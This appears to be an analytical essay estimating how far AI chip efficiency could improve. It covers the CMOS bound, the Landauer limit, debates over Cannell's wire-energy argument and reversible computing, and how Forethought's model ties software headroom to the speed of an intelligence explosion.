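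In an AI-technology explosion, however, the number of chip factories stays fixed. Factories produce wafers, the discs of silicon from which chips are cut, so the relevant measure is how many FLOP per second the chips from one wafer can deliver. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to Forethought's use of FLOP per joule. The authors agreed that chip technology can improve without changing FLOP per joule. They had chosen the unit because it let them estimate each factor cleanly, and they still believed their combined total for chip technology and chip production was right.

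That reply works for a full-stack explosion, in which AI and robots can build factories until energy runs short, but it doesn't justify using 2 OOMs as an estimate of what fixed factories could add. For example, Rubin contains two main pieces of silicon, each about as large as the H100's single piece, and performs four times as many 16-bit FLOP per second as the H100. Output per piece has therefore doubled. Better energy efficiency accounts for a factor of only 1.2, and the other factor of 1.6 comes from running more power through the same area. A company gets the full doubling only if it has spare electricity, and otherwise gets the factor of 1.2.

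How far output per wafer could rise is less clear, because heat eventually limits how much power a piece of silicon can take. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates a ceiling for a single chip of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 32 bits, and expects progress to stop between 2027 and 2035 as transistors stop shrinking. NVIDIA lists 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for Rubin, so less than one OOM would remain. However, 32-bit performance is a poor guide to AI performance, since NVIDIA now devotes most of its effort to much lower precisions. Silicon may not be the scarce part anyway, since packaging and high-bandwidth memory were the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

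Measuring headroom per dollar gives a third answer. At 2023 prices, an H100 cost about $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000, so halving its energy use would have saved less than 5% of the total. If chips became free and electricity stayed at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy 3.6 × 10⁷ joules, enough for about 10²² FLOP at 16 bits at the CMOS limit. An H100 running at full speed for five years delivers about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. The gap is more than 2,000-fold, or 3.3 OOMs, which is one OOM more than the headroom per joule. Chips will not become free, but the calculation shows how much of today's cost the energy model leaves out.

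Performance per dollar has also been rising a little faster than efficiency. Epoch AI finds that it grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with hardly any growth until mid-2024 and then a rapid rise as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. To compare chips at different precisions, Epoch multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits, so a 4-bit operation counts for a quarter of a 16-bit one. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e has almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100. Some of that advantage isn't technological, because Google pays what it costs to have the chip made, while H100 buyers also pay NVIDIA's profit margin.

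### Memory, utilisation and specialised chips

The energy model's largest omission is probably memory. Ho and colleagues count only the short wires inside the arithmetic units, but chips also fetch numbers from separate memory chips. Fetching takes about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, or 80 for a 16-bit number. The H100 uses 0.7 picojoules for a 16-bit FLOP, so one fetch takes as much energy as 110 FLOP. At the CMOS limit, one fetch would take as much energy as 23,000 FLOP. Unless memory improved too, a chip would have to use each number it fetched tens of thousands of times to keep memory from dominating its energy use.

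The energy used to access memory could limit Rubin's efficiency long before its arithmetic reaches the CMOS limit. Rubin's memory can deliver 19.2 trillion bytes per second, which at 5 picojoules per bit would take about 770 watts, a third of the chip's power. Newer memory may use somewhat less energy per bit. But if neither that energy nor the memory traffic per FLOP falls, eliminating every other loss would make Rubin only three times as efficient. Reaching the CMOS limit at 16 bits would require the energy spent on memory per FLOP to fall more than fiftyfold. Designers can achieve part of that reduction by keeping more data on the chip or reusing it more often. The limit is best read as a bound on arithmetic, and real chips may never approach it.

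FLOP per joule can also understate progress because it leaves out improvements in memory. Chips running a model often spend more time waiting for memory than doing arithmetic, so faster memory and better links between chips can raise useful output without raising peak FLOP per joule. In a favourable case, running one large reasoning model, NVIDIA advertises up to 10 times as many tokens per megawatt from Rubin as from Blackwell, although Rubin's 4-bit efficiency is probably less than twice Blackwell's. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an index from November 2026 that compares chips on memory and communication as well as FLOP per second.

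Data sheets also give peak speeds, which no training run achieves. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) found that better software alone raised the share of peak speed that H100s achieved from 34% to 54% during 2024, when training a model the size of GPT-3 in 16-bit. Perfect utilisation would add less than another twofold gain (0.3 OOMs), which would again count as a software gain. At 8 bits, the share reached only 39.5%. The H100's peak speed is twice as high at 8 bits as at 16, so switching made training only about 1.5 times as fast. Comparisons of peak speeds therefore overstate what lower precision has delivered so far.

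The limit also applies only to CMOS, which Ho and colleagues define as digital chips that compute with electric charge, keep memory and logic apart, and lose nearly all the energy of each switch as heat. This definition excludes analogue chips, optical links, computing inside memory, and circuits that recover energy. Some of these could arrive well before CMOS reaches its limit, and a company could combine them with ordinary transistors.

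A chip hard-wired for a single model would be another way around the limit. Engineers would build the model's weights into the circuits, so the chip would not have to fetch them, and multiplying by a fixed number takes fewer transistors than multiplying by any number. Ho and colleagues allow for specialised chips with little control circuitry, but their count still starts from a general multiplier, so it leaves out the transistors saved by fixing the weights. However, such a chip can run only the model it was built for. It could not train a successor, and during an explosion in which software improves every few months, it might be obsolete before the factory had made many copies.

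## The Landauer limit and what might lie beyond it

Davidson and colleagues' larger estimate for chip technology, about 6 OOMs, includes gains well beyond what CMOS allows. They derive it from a law of physics about erasing information, which applies to any computer that discards information, whatever it is made of.

### From one erased bit to 6.5 OOMs

The physicist Rolf Landauer proposed the law in 1961. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0. The cell had two possible states and now has one, so its entropy has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and they gain it as heat. At temperature T, the heat is at least kT ln 2. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this comes to

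1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

One joule is therefore enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. The heat from a single erasure is so small that nobody measured it until 2012. Johnston (2012) reports in *Wiping data will cost you energy* that physicists used a laser to trap a tiny bead between two wells and tracked it as it flipped from one to the other.

To turn erasures into FLOP, Davidson and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers. Each operation takes in two numbers and gives out one, so 8 bits disappear. They allow a little more for intermediate steps and round the total to 10 erasures per FLOP. The rest is division:

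1. 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per FLOP = 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.
2. Chips of early 2025 reached about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, so the room for improvement is a factor of 3.5 million, or 6.5 OOMs.

Their summary rounds this figure down to "about 6". At the same 8-bit precision, the CMOS bound is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, so 4.5 of the 6.5 OOMs would have to come from technology that replaces CMOS.

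The limit is proportional to temperature, so a colder chip could in theory do more computation per joule, but on Earth the energy used for refrigeration cancels the gain. At 4 kelvin, the minimum heat per erasure is 75 times smaller than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator uses 74 joules of work to remove each joule of heat, so the total energy per erasure is the same. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, describes a superconducting memory bit that flips at about 4 kelvin using an estimated five times the limit at that temperature. With a perfect refrigerator, it would use five times the room-temperature limit, and real refrigerators need several times more work.

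### Erasures inside a multiplier

Ten erasures per FLOP is little more than the difference in bits between an operation's inputs and its output. Ordinary circuits lose far more bits in the intermediate steps. *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing* (DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues, 2016) reworks Landauer's example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Two random inputs carry 2 bits of information and the output carries 0.8, so the gate loses 1.2 bits. Most common logic gates lose about 1 bit per use when their inputs are random.

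A multiplier therefore loses roughly one bit per gate. A standard 8-bit design starts with 64 AND gates, one for each pair of bits. It then sums the results with 48 full adders of five gates each and 8 half adders of two gates each, which makes 64 + 240 + 16 = 320 gates. In AI chips, an addition usually follows each multiplication and counts as a second FLOP. A 16-bit adder needs another 80 gates, so together the two operations lose about 400 bits, or 200 per FLOP. That is 20 times what Davidson and colleagues allow, and it cuts the headroom by 1.3 OOMs to 5.2.

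Control circuitry would cut the headroom further. If a chip used ten times as many gates as the bare arithmetic needs, as the H100 seems to, and all of them switched, it would lose 2,000 bits per FLOP and the headroom would be 4.2 OOMs. This is close to the top of the range DeBenedictis and colleagues give for computers in 2016, which used 100 to 10,000 times the minimum energy per logic operation.

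The number of erasures could also be lower than 10. When a chip adds a product to a running total and keeps both of the numbers it multiplied, no information disappears, because subtracting the product would restore the old total. Neural networks do this constantly, since they reuse the same weights. DeBenedictis and colleagues also show that a device loses very little information if it rarely changes state. Their example is an artificial synapse that learns something new once in 10,000 steps and loses about a thousandth of a bit per step.

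But a multiplier can get down to 10 erasures only if it clears its hundreds of intermediate bits without erasing them, which requires reversible logic. Davidson and colleagues present their result, which they round to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, as a rough limit for non-reversible computing, and treat reversible computing as a possible further gain. Their figure already assumes, though, that each operation is almost entirely reversible inside. For chips built from ordinary gates, 5.2 OOMs is the better figure, even if each gate reaches the Landauer limit.

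### The energy of a reliable bit

Real gates also need a margin against noise. If an energy E holds a bit in place, thermal noise flips it with a probability of about e^(−E/kT). This is about 2% at 0.1 electronvolts, which would make a computer useless, and about 1 in 10¹⁷ at 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), which is 56 times the Landauer minimum. A conventional chip turns all of this energy into heat when it resets the bit, so the margin removes another 1.7 OOMs of room for efficiency gains and leaves 3.5.

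Whether physics requires this loss is disputed. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a LessWrong post by DaemonicSigil, argues that it doesn't, because a circuit could hold a bit securely with 1 electronvolt and recover most of that energy when erasing it, so that only kT ln 2 becomes heat. Jacob Cannell, whose work the post criticises, replied that kT ln 2 applies only to erasures that take almost unlimited time or fail half the time. Both agree that today's chips lose the whole electronvolt or more. An AI-technology explosion could gain these 1.7 OOMs only by finding a practical circuit that reuses the energy of its bits. Nobody has built one that comes close to the minimum at useful speeds.

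### Cannell's argument from wires

Cannell gave the most detailed case for a low ceiling in *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know* (2022). He argues that the brain is within about one OOM of the practical limits for its kind of computing, and that 2021 GPUs were within one or two OOMs of theirs. If he is right, AI hardware will have used up most of its room to improve by the time it matches the brain's efficiency, and an intelligence explosion would gain little from better chips. If the brain were instead 6 OOMs below the limit, chips could improve by 6 OOMs after matching it, and an explosion could compress that progress into a short time.

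His argument rests mainly on wires, which take up most of the volume of both brains and chips. It runs as follows:

1. A wire is a row of tiles about a nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron. Each tile has to take over the bit from the tile before it.
2. Each of these steps uses at least the energy of a reliable bit, about 1 electronvolt.
3. Over a million tiles, this adds up to roughly 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per bit for each millimetre of wire. Lower voltages and heavy error correction could bring it down to about 10.
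4. Wires in real chips use about this much, so they have little room to improve.

He calculates that the brain's wiring needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt. He adds a similar amount for the synapses, assuming each performs something like an 8-bit multiplication by moving about 100,000 charged particles. The whole brain runs on about 10 watts, so its power use can't be far above this minimum.

Cannell's wiring figure gives nearly the same efficiency ceiling for chips as the CMOS model. If each of the 200 gates per FLOP charges 50 nanometres of wire, the middle of Ho and colleagues' range, then at 100 femtojoules per millimetre the wires use 10⁻¹⁵ joules per FLOP. This limits the chip to 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, 2 OOMs above today's chips. At 10 femtojoules per millimetre, the limit would be 3 OOMs above today's chips.

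### Replies to Cannell

In 2023 a prize contest on LessWrong invited people to check these claims. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), the physicist Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, rejects the idea that a wire passes a bit along from tile to tile. He argues that erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy but moving one doesn't. For example, all the data stored on Earth travels around the sun every year for practically no energy. He also points out that the voltage in a short wire on a chip rises along its whole length at almost the same time.

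Byrnes has another explanation for the energy that chip wires use. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, whereas a signal on a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise. Chips use the transistor's voltage for both. The energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires lose (500 ÷ 0.7)², or about 500,000, times as much energy as they need to (5.7 OOMs).

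This also explains why Cannell's figure matches real chips. With the capacitance in Ho and colleagues' model, 2 × 10⁻¹³ farads per millimetre, a wire at 500 millivolts that changes state half the time uses

½ × 2 × 10⁻¹³ × 0.5² = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules

or 25 femtojoules per bit for each millimetre. The result is within Cannell's range but involves no tiles, so the match is no evidence for his model.

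A counterexample shows more directly that his limit isn't a law of nature. In a comment quoted in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), a reader called spxtr considers 100 metres of thick coaxial cable carrying a 1-watt signal. More than 90% of the signal turns into heat, but in theory the cable can carry 160 billion bits per second. That works out to about 0.06 femtojoules of heat per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. The contest's organiser, who had given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical and judged the tile model likely invalid.

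DaemonicSigil also objects to Cannell's synapse calculation, in which an analogue multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts. A digital multiplication could take less than 0.32 electronvolts, because two 8-bit numbers contain only 16 bits to erase. The brain's method may be efficient for an analogue device, but other devices don't have to copy it. The 0.32 figure, like that of Davidson and colleagues, leaves out the bits that an ordinary multiplier loses in its intermediate steps.

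Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers, the kind that engineers know how to build. He added that better wires would not be enough. By his estimate, wires account for about 90% of the energy, so even wires that used none would improve efficiency only tenfold. Markov's *Limits on fundamental limits to computation* (2014) puts the share for wires and the amplifiers along them at 30% to 60%, which would limit the gain to 2.5-fold. Any larger gain would also require more efficient switches.

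Byrnes lists several devices that could work at much lower voltages. One is a tiny mechanical switch that carries hundreds of electron charges, so a small voltage can move it. Another is a piezoelectric converter, which would raise the wire's voltage just before the transistor. A group at IBM worked on such converters but seems to have stopped. Byrnes believes the physics behind these ideas is sound but doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

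So Cannell's limit is a fairly good forecast for chips made of ordinary transistors, but it isn't a fundamental physical limit. Whether an AI-technology explosion could exceed this limit depends on whether AI researchers could develop a low-voltage switch that factories can make by the billion. The argument from wires gives no reason to think this impossible.

### The brain and the chip in FLOP per joule

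If a chip needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to match the brain, and the brain uses 10 watts, the brain's efficiency is equivalent to 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule. The table compares this with today's chips and with the limits, using 8-bit numbers for everything except the brain.

| System or limit | FLOP per joule | OOMs above a current chip |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI chip | about 10¹³ | 0 |
| Human brain | 10¹⁴ (range 10¹² to 10¹⁶) | 1 (−1 to 3) |
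| CMOS bound | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.1 |
| Ordinary gates, 1 electronvolt per lost bit | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 3.5 |
| Ordinary gates, Landauer minimum | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 5.2 |
| 10 erasures per FLOP, Landauer minimum | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 |

The rows for ordinary gates leave out the wires and control circuitry, so a real chip would do worse.

Cannell was partly responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had said the brain was about 6 OOMs below the thermodynamic limit. On the middle estimate for the brain, both are roughly right, but about different limits. The brain is 5.5 OOMs below the limit in the bottom row of the table and only 1.1 OOMs below the CMOS bound.

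Two physicists interviewed for Open Philanthropy also thought the brain was far from the Landauer limit. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert notes that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, and expects this to be very inefficient compared with the theoretical minimum. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel agrees that biology can be very efficient in some cases but thinks the brain's computing is very unlikely to come near the limit.

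The brain's row is the least certain in the table, both because of its range and because, as a commenter on the contest results pointed out, FLOP and synaptic operations are different kinds of quantity. FLOP per second measures how fast a machine multiplies and adds numbers, which people do extremely slowly. Better software could lower the brain's figure without any change in the brain or the chip, so we can't use the comparison to tell how much further chips could improve.

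### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer merges different states into one, which never happens if every step can run backwards. An AND gate can't run backwards, because an output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs. A reversible version keeps both inputs and flips a third bit if both are 1. Repeating the operation restores the original state.

The obvious difficulty is that a computer that never discards anything fills up with intermediate results. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed how to clear them without erasing them:

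1. The computer runs the calculation forwards and keeps every intermediate result.
2. It copies the answer into blank memory.
3. It runs the calculation backwards, which returns all the intermediate results to their starting values.

A reversible computer undoes its intermediate steps, leaving only the inputs and the answer. Any calculation can run this way, so in principle there is no minimum energy per FLOP. This method takes roughly twice as many steps, plus memory to hold the intermediate results until the computer has undone them. A chip could keep the memory small by undoing each multiplication straight away, but it would still do twice the work. Correcting random errors also takes some energy, because the computer has to erase its record of each one.

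Reversible logic doesn't save energy unless the circuit also moves charge gradually. A conventional chip connects a wire directly to the full supply voltage, which turns much of the energy into heat. Adiabatic computing raises the voltage gradually, so less energy turns into heat and the circuit can recover most of the rest when the voltage falls.

The saving depends on running the chips slowly. Hannah Earley of Vaire, a British company that develops reversible chips, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy use to a quarter. Two chips at half speed therefore do as much work per second as one at full speed, on half the power. By the same rule, each OOM of energy efficiency requires ten times as many chips.

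This trade-off suits a company that is short of electricity. In an AI-technology explosion, however, the number of chip factories is fixed, and running chips more slowly reduces the computing each wafer delivers. Cooler chips can sit closer together, as FirstPrinciples notes, which saves space and shortens the links between them. But packing chips more closely doesn't increase the number the factories can make.

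Leakage sets another limit on slowing down, because a slower chip leaks for longer during each operation. An idealised calculation shows how much this matters. The H100 uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit FLOP, and modern transistors would leak about 10⁻¹⁷ joules in the time one FLOP takes. Suppose a reversible chip started from the same figures, with no overhead. If it ran s times more slowly, it would use

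7 × 10⁻¹³ ÷ s + 10⁻¹⁷ × s joules per FLOP

The total is smallest when s is about 265, at 1/130 of the H100's. So a company could gain 2.1 OOMs in energy efficiency, but it would need about 265 times as many chips to do the same work in the same time. The resulting efficiency, 1.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, is slightly below the 16-bit CMOS bound. Going well beyond that bound would take switches that leak less or lose less energy at a given speed.

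Michael Frank, one of the field's leading researchers, considers this last problem the biggest. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), he says that nobody knows of a fundamental limit on how fast a reversible device can run for a given energy loss, though one may exist. He thinks the change to reversible computing may take decades even after researchers solve the fundamental problems.

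Markov is more sceptical, arguing that reversible logic can't save much in conventional chips because so much of their energy goes into wires. Adiabatic circuits partly avoid this problem, since they can recover charge from wires as well as gates. Cannell expects reversible computers to be bulky and extremely sensitive to noise, and doubts they would suit every algorithm. AI training is relatively well suited to them because it consists mostly of matrix multiplications that many slow chips can share, although the chips then have to exchange more data.

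### Reversible hardware by 2026

The most advanced reversible chip with published results is Vaire's Ice River, which Frank helped develop. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* explains that the chip combines reversible logic with gradual changes in voltage. According to eeNews Europe, it contains simple circuits, such as adders, and a resonator, which stores energy from one clock cycle for use in the next. The company put most of its effort into the resonator.

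Vaire had told Fortune (2025) that its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations. Science News' *Low power, high tech* reports that when Vaire tested the chip in August 2025, it used about 30% less energy than a conventional chip doing the same computations. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors. If the factor is the energy a conventional circuit would use divided by the energy Vaire's circuit uses, 1.41 corresponds to a saving of 29%, close to the test result.

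The adder gained 0.15 OOMs, and even that is relative to a conventional chip made with the same 22-nanometre process, which is several generations behind the one used for leading AI chips. The test chip ran at 500 megahertz, and Vaire is aiming for 1 gigahertz in production. With its second test chip, Vaire is focusing on the logic and hopes to compete with ordinary chips on performance, power and area together.

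Superconducting circuits have reduced energy per operation much further. Markov cites reversible ones that ran at 4 kelvin and dissipated less energy than the Landauer limit, which confirms that reversible devices can go below it. However, he found that they apparently did not scale to large sizes and were no more practical than other refrigerated circuits.

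## How the distance to the ceiling sets the speed of the explosion

A ceiling slows software progress long before software reaches it, because improvements get harder to find as fewer remain. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's model for Forethought uses this effect to forecast the speed of the explosion from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of software headroom. The model starts at full automation of AI research and covers only a software explosion.

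### How the model works

The model has three equations:

rate of change of S = a × R^λ × S^(1 − β)

R = (b × L)^α × (c × C)^(1 − α)

L = d × S

S is the level of software, R is research effort, L is research labour and C is the fixed stock of compute for experiments. The constants a, b, c and d fit the model to its starting speed. The third equation creates the feedback loop, because better software means more labour. Labour's weight in research, α, is 0.5 in the central case. The exponent λ is 0.6 to account for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

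Combining the equations shows that the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα − β). Better software raises growth by supplying labour, which is the λα part, and lowers it by using up easy improvements, which is the β part. The returns to software research, r, are the ratio λα ÷ β, so growth accelerates if r is above 1. The model also needs λα by itself, written p, which is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when a company doubles its parallel labour. Its central value is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The two parameters give a simple rule:

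next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

If p is 0.3 and r is 1.2, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the last. With the same p, each doubling takes 11% less time if r is 2.4 and 5% more if r is 0.8.

The first doubling time depends on how much full automation speeds up research. Software has recently doubled about every three months, so an initial speed-up of 8 shortens the doubling time to 11 days. Five AI researchers estimated the speed-up in overall AI progress, and their answers averaged 5, which corresponds to 10 for software alone if software accounts for half of all progress. When they estimated the sources of the speed-up separately, the total for software came to 28.

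The model's equations imply that the pace increases by a factor of 15. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Faster thinking helps more because it doesn't cause duplicated work. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

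Each time software doubles, r falls by the same amount, until it reaches zero at the ceiling. After half of those doublings, r is half its starting value. An explosion that begins with r above 1 therefore accelerates until r falls to 1 and then slows down.

### Where the value of r comes from

Forethought starts from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency in image recognition doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. It then makes five adjustments to get the model's median.

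| Step | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for image recognition | none | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design for | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

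The first adjustment changes the unit from training efficiency to copies of the AI. A developer that doubles its training efficiency can train a more capable model on the same chips. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that this is equivalent to doubling the number of copies 1.7 times, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5 times. Forethought settles on 2. The factor of 1.45 is a judgement, not a calculated value. Without it, the later steps would reduce r to about 0.8, and progress would slow from the start.

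The factor of 0.75 is a compromise between halving r and leaving it unchanged. In the past, labour and compute both grew, so some of the measured progress came from compute. If experimental compute grew as fast as labour, r should be halved, because the model gives the two equal weight. If only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, their number has not grown and r needs no correction. Halving r at this step would give a final value of about 0.8 instead of 1.2.

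The factor of 9/16 is Epoch AI's doubling time for image recognition, nine months, divided by OpenAI's, 16 months. OpenAI held the level of capability fixed, so its figure leaves out algorithms that became useful only because researchers had more hardware.

The last step depends on the distance to the ceiling. Forethought assumes that software is about 10 OOMs from its limits and will advance 3 OOMs by 2030, so r falls by three-tenths. Elsewhere in the same paper, the central estimate puts the ceiling 14 OOMs away five years before full automation. At that distance, r would fall only to 1.3. It would fall to 1.1 if the ceiling were 9 OOMs away and to 1.4 if it were 19. A more distant ceiling therefore goes with a higher r at the start. This link makes both very large and very small explosions more likely, but the simulation leaves it out because it draws r and the ceiling independently.

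Forethought also checks the result by counting only reductions in the cost of running AI, which avoids the speculative step of converting gains in capability into extra copies. This gives an r of 1 to 2. Epoch AI's estimates of r for other kinds of software range more widely, from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for one class of problem-solving programs.

The model draws r from a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6, so r starts above 1 in 58% of cases. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had already argued from similar evidence that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models are badly specified.

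The estimate of r may also credit researchers with gains that depended on larger training runs. Most earlier work ignored this problem, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The factor of 9/16 corrects for it, but that factor comes from image recognition, and the correction for language models could be much larger or smaller.

Even with a perfect measurement of r, we would know little about the whole course of an explosion. Ord shows that returns over a limited stretch can neither confirm nor rule out explosive growth, because weak returns in one stretch can be offset by strong returns in another. In its model, Forethought fills in all the unmeasured values of r by assuming that r declines in equal steps.

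### When progress reaches its top speed

Because the steps are equal, we can calculate the top speed directly. Let N be the number of software doublings between the start and the ceiling, and let r be the starting value.

1. After n doublings, the returns have fallen to r × (1 − n/N).
2. Progress stops accelerating when this equals 1, which happens after a share 1 − 1/r of the distance.
3. Up to that point, each doubling multiplies the speed by 2 to the power p × (1 − 1/current r). Adding up these exponents, with an integral in place of the sum, gives

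top speed = starting speed × 2^(N × p × (1 − 1/r − ln(r)/r))

At the median r of 1.2, progress stops accelerating after one-sixth of the distance to the ceiling. At an r of 2.4, it accelerates for seven-twelfths of the distance. These shares don't depend on how far away the ceiling is, but a more distant ceiling allows more doublings within the same share, so progress reaches a higher speed before it slows.

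The formula requires the number of software doublings in an OOM of headroom. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, but the ceiling is measured in training efficiency, while software in the model is measured in copies. Forethought treats one OOM as a year of AI progress at recent rates, and a year as four doublings of effective compute. Each doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings of copies, so an OOM of headroom should be eight software doublings.

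The published results fit this reading. Ten years of overall AI progress equal 20 years of software progress, or 80 doublings at one every three months. If each OOM contained only four doublings, even the highest ceiling would allow only 64, so no run could produce ten years of progress. But 18% of the runs do so within one year.

The top speed of progress depends heavily on the conversion. The table shows the top speed as a multiple of the starting speed, assuming r is 2.4 and p is 0.3.

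| Software doublings per OOM | Ceiling at 6 OOMs | 11 OOMs | 16 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 (software counted in training efficiency) | 2.5 | 5 | 11 |
| 6.6 (copies, without rounding) | 6 | 28 | 125 |
| 8 (copies, as the published results imply) | 9 | 55 | 336 |

Rounding 3.3 doublings up to 4 therefore doubles the top speed for the middle ceiling. But at the median r of 1.2, the ceiling hardly affects the top speed. With eight doublings per OOM, the top speed is 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5 times the starting speed for the three ceilings.

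The same rule shows how much progress an explosion would bring in its first year. These figures use an initial speed-up of 8, a p of 0.3 and eight doublings per OOM.

| Starting r | Ceiling at 6 OOMs | 11 OOMs | 16 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.9 years of AI progress | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| 2.4 | 5.7 | 10.1 | 14.6 |

If r starts below 1, progress slows from the beginning and the ceiling has almost no effect on it. At the median r, moving the ceiling from 6 to 16 OOMs adds less than two years of progress. Software covers about 40% of the distance to the middle ceiling in the first year, and more than 40% of the distance still remains after three years.

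At an r of 2.4, software uses up over 90% of its headroom in the first year, so the ceiling largely determines how big the explosion is. With the ceiling at 11 orders of magnitude, about nine of the ten years of progress happen within four months, and software doubles every five hours near the peak. The starting r is at least 2.4 in 18% of the model's draws.

### The published forecast

Forethought made its forecast by running the model many times with different values for the initial speed-up, r, p and the distance to the ceiling. The table shows the share of runs in which at least 3 or 10 years of AI progress happened within one year or four months. It includes a variant that allows for the time needed to retrain models and one in which automation arrives gradually.

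| Version | 3 years in one year | 3 years in four months | 10 years in one year | 10 years in four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 57% | 41% | 18% | 12% |
| With retraining time | 57% | 41% | 19% | 14% |
| Gradual automation | 59% | 48% | 32% | 24% |

When comparing the variants, Forethought puts the main model at 56% and 17%, so a difference of one or two percentage points means little. Forethought says readers should take at most one significant figure seriously.

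The chance of 3 years of progress within a year depends mainly on the initial speed-up. Three years of progress equals 24 software doublings, which take a year if software progress stays at 6 times its recent pace. The initial speed-up is drawn log-uniformly from 2 to 32, so it is at least 6 in 60% of runs. That is close to the published 57% chance, so later acceleration and slowing roughly cancel out. The ceiling has little influence because even the lowest one allows twice as many doublings as 3 years of progress requires.

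Ten years of progress, by contrast, requires a ceiling at least 10 OOMs away. The model samples the ceiling uniformly between 6 and 16 OOMs, so 40% of runs can't reach ten years however high r is. About 30% of the remaining runs do, which is 18% of all runs. If better evidence showed that the ceiling was below 10 OOMs, the 18% would drop to zero, while the 57% would hardly change. Thirty years of progress in one year would take 30 OOMs of headroom, so Forethought doesn't expect it unless AI moves to a fundamentally new paradigm.

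In the gradual version, AI initially makes software progress 10% faster, and this boost grows steadily to its full size over the five years before full automation. The median r is higher, at 1.7, because the model simulates the decline that the main version subtracts in advance. The ceiling is 9 to 19 OOMs away, so 90% of runs have room for the 10 OOMs that ten years of progress requires, compared with 60% in the main version. This and the higher r probably explain why the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%.

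### Other ways to model the approach to a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls in equal steps, but they say this could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might stay close to their present level until software is within an order of magnitude of the ceiling, or they might worsen much sooner if the remaining improvements require experiments too large for the available chips.

*GATE* handles its ceiling differently. It first calculates how fast software would grow without any limit, then multiplies that rate by the share of the distance left, measured in OOMs:

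share left = (log of ceiling − log of current level) ÷ (log of ceiling − log of starting level)

Halfway to the ceiling, software grows half as fast as it otherwise would. This slows growth from the outset but doesn't weaken the feedback. Suppose this term replaced the falling r in Forethought's model, with r fixed at 2.4 and the ceiling 11 OOMs away. Progress would keep accelerating until about one OOM was left, when it would peak at roughly 1,500 times its starting speed instead of 55. With r fixed at 1.2, the peak would be 2.5 times the starting speed instead of 1.3. The top speed in a strong explosion therefore depends as much on how returns decline as on where the ceiling is, and there is hardly any evidence about how they decline.

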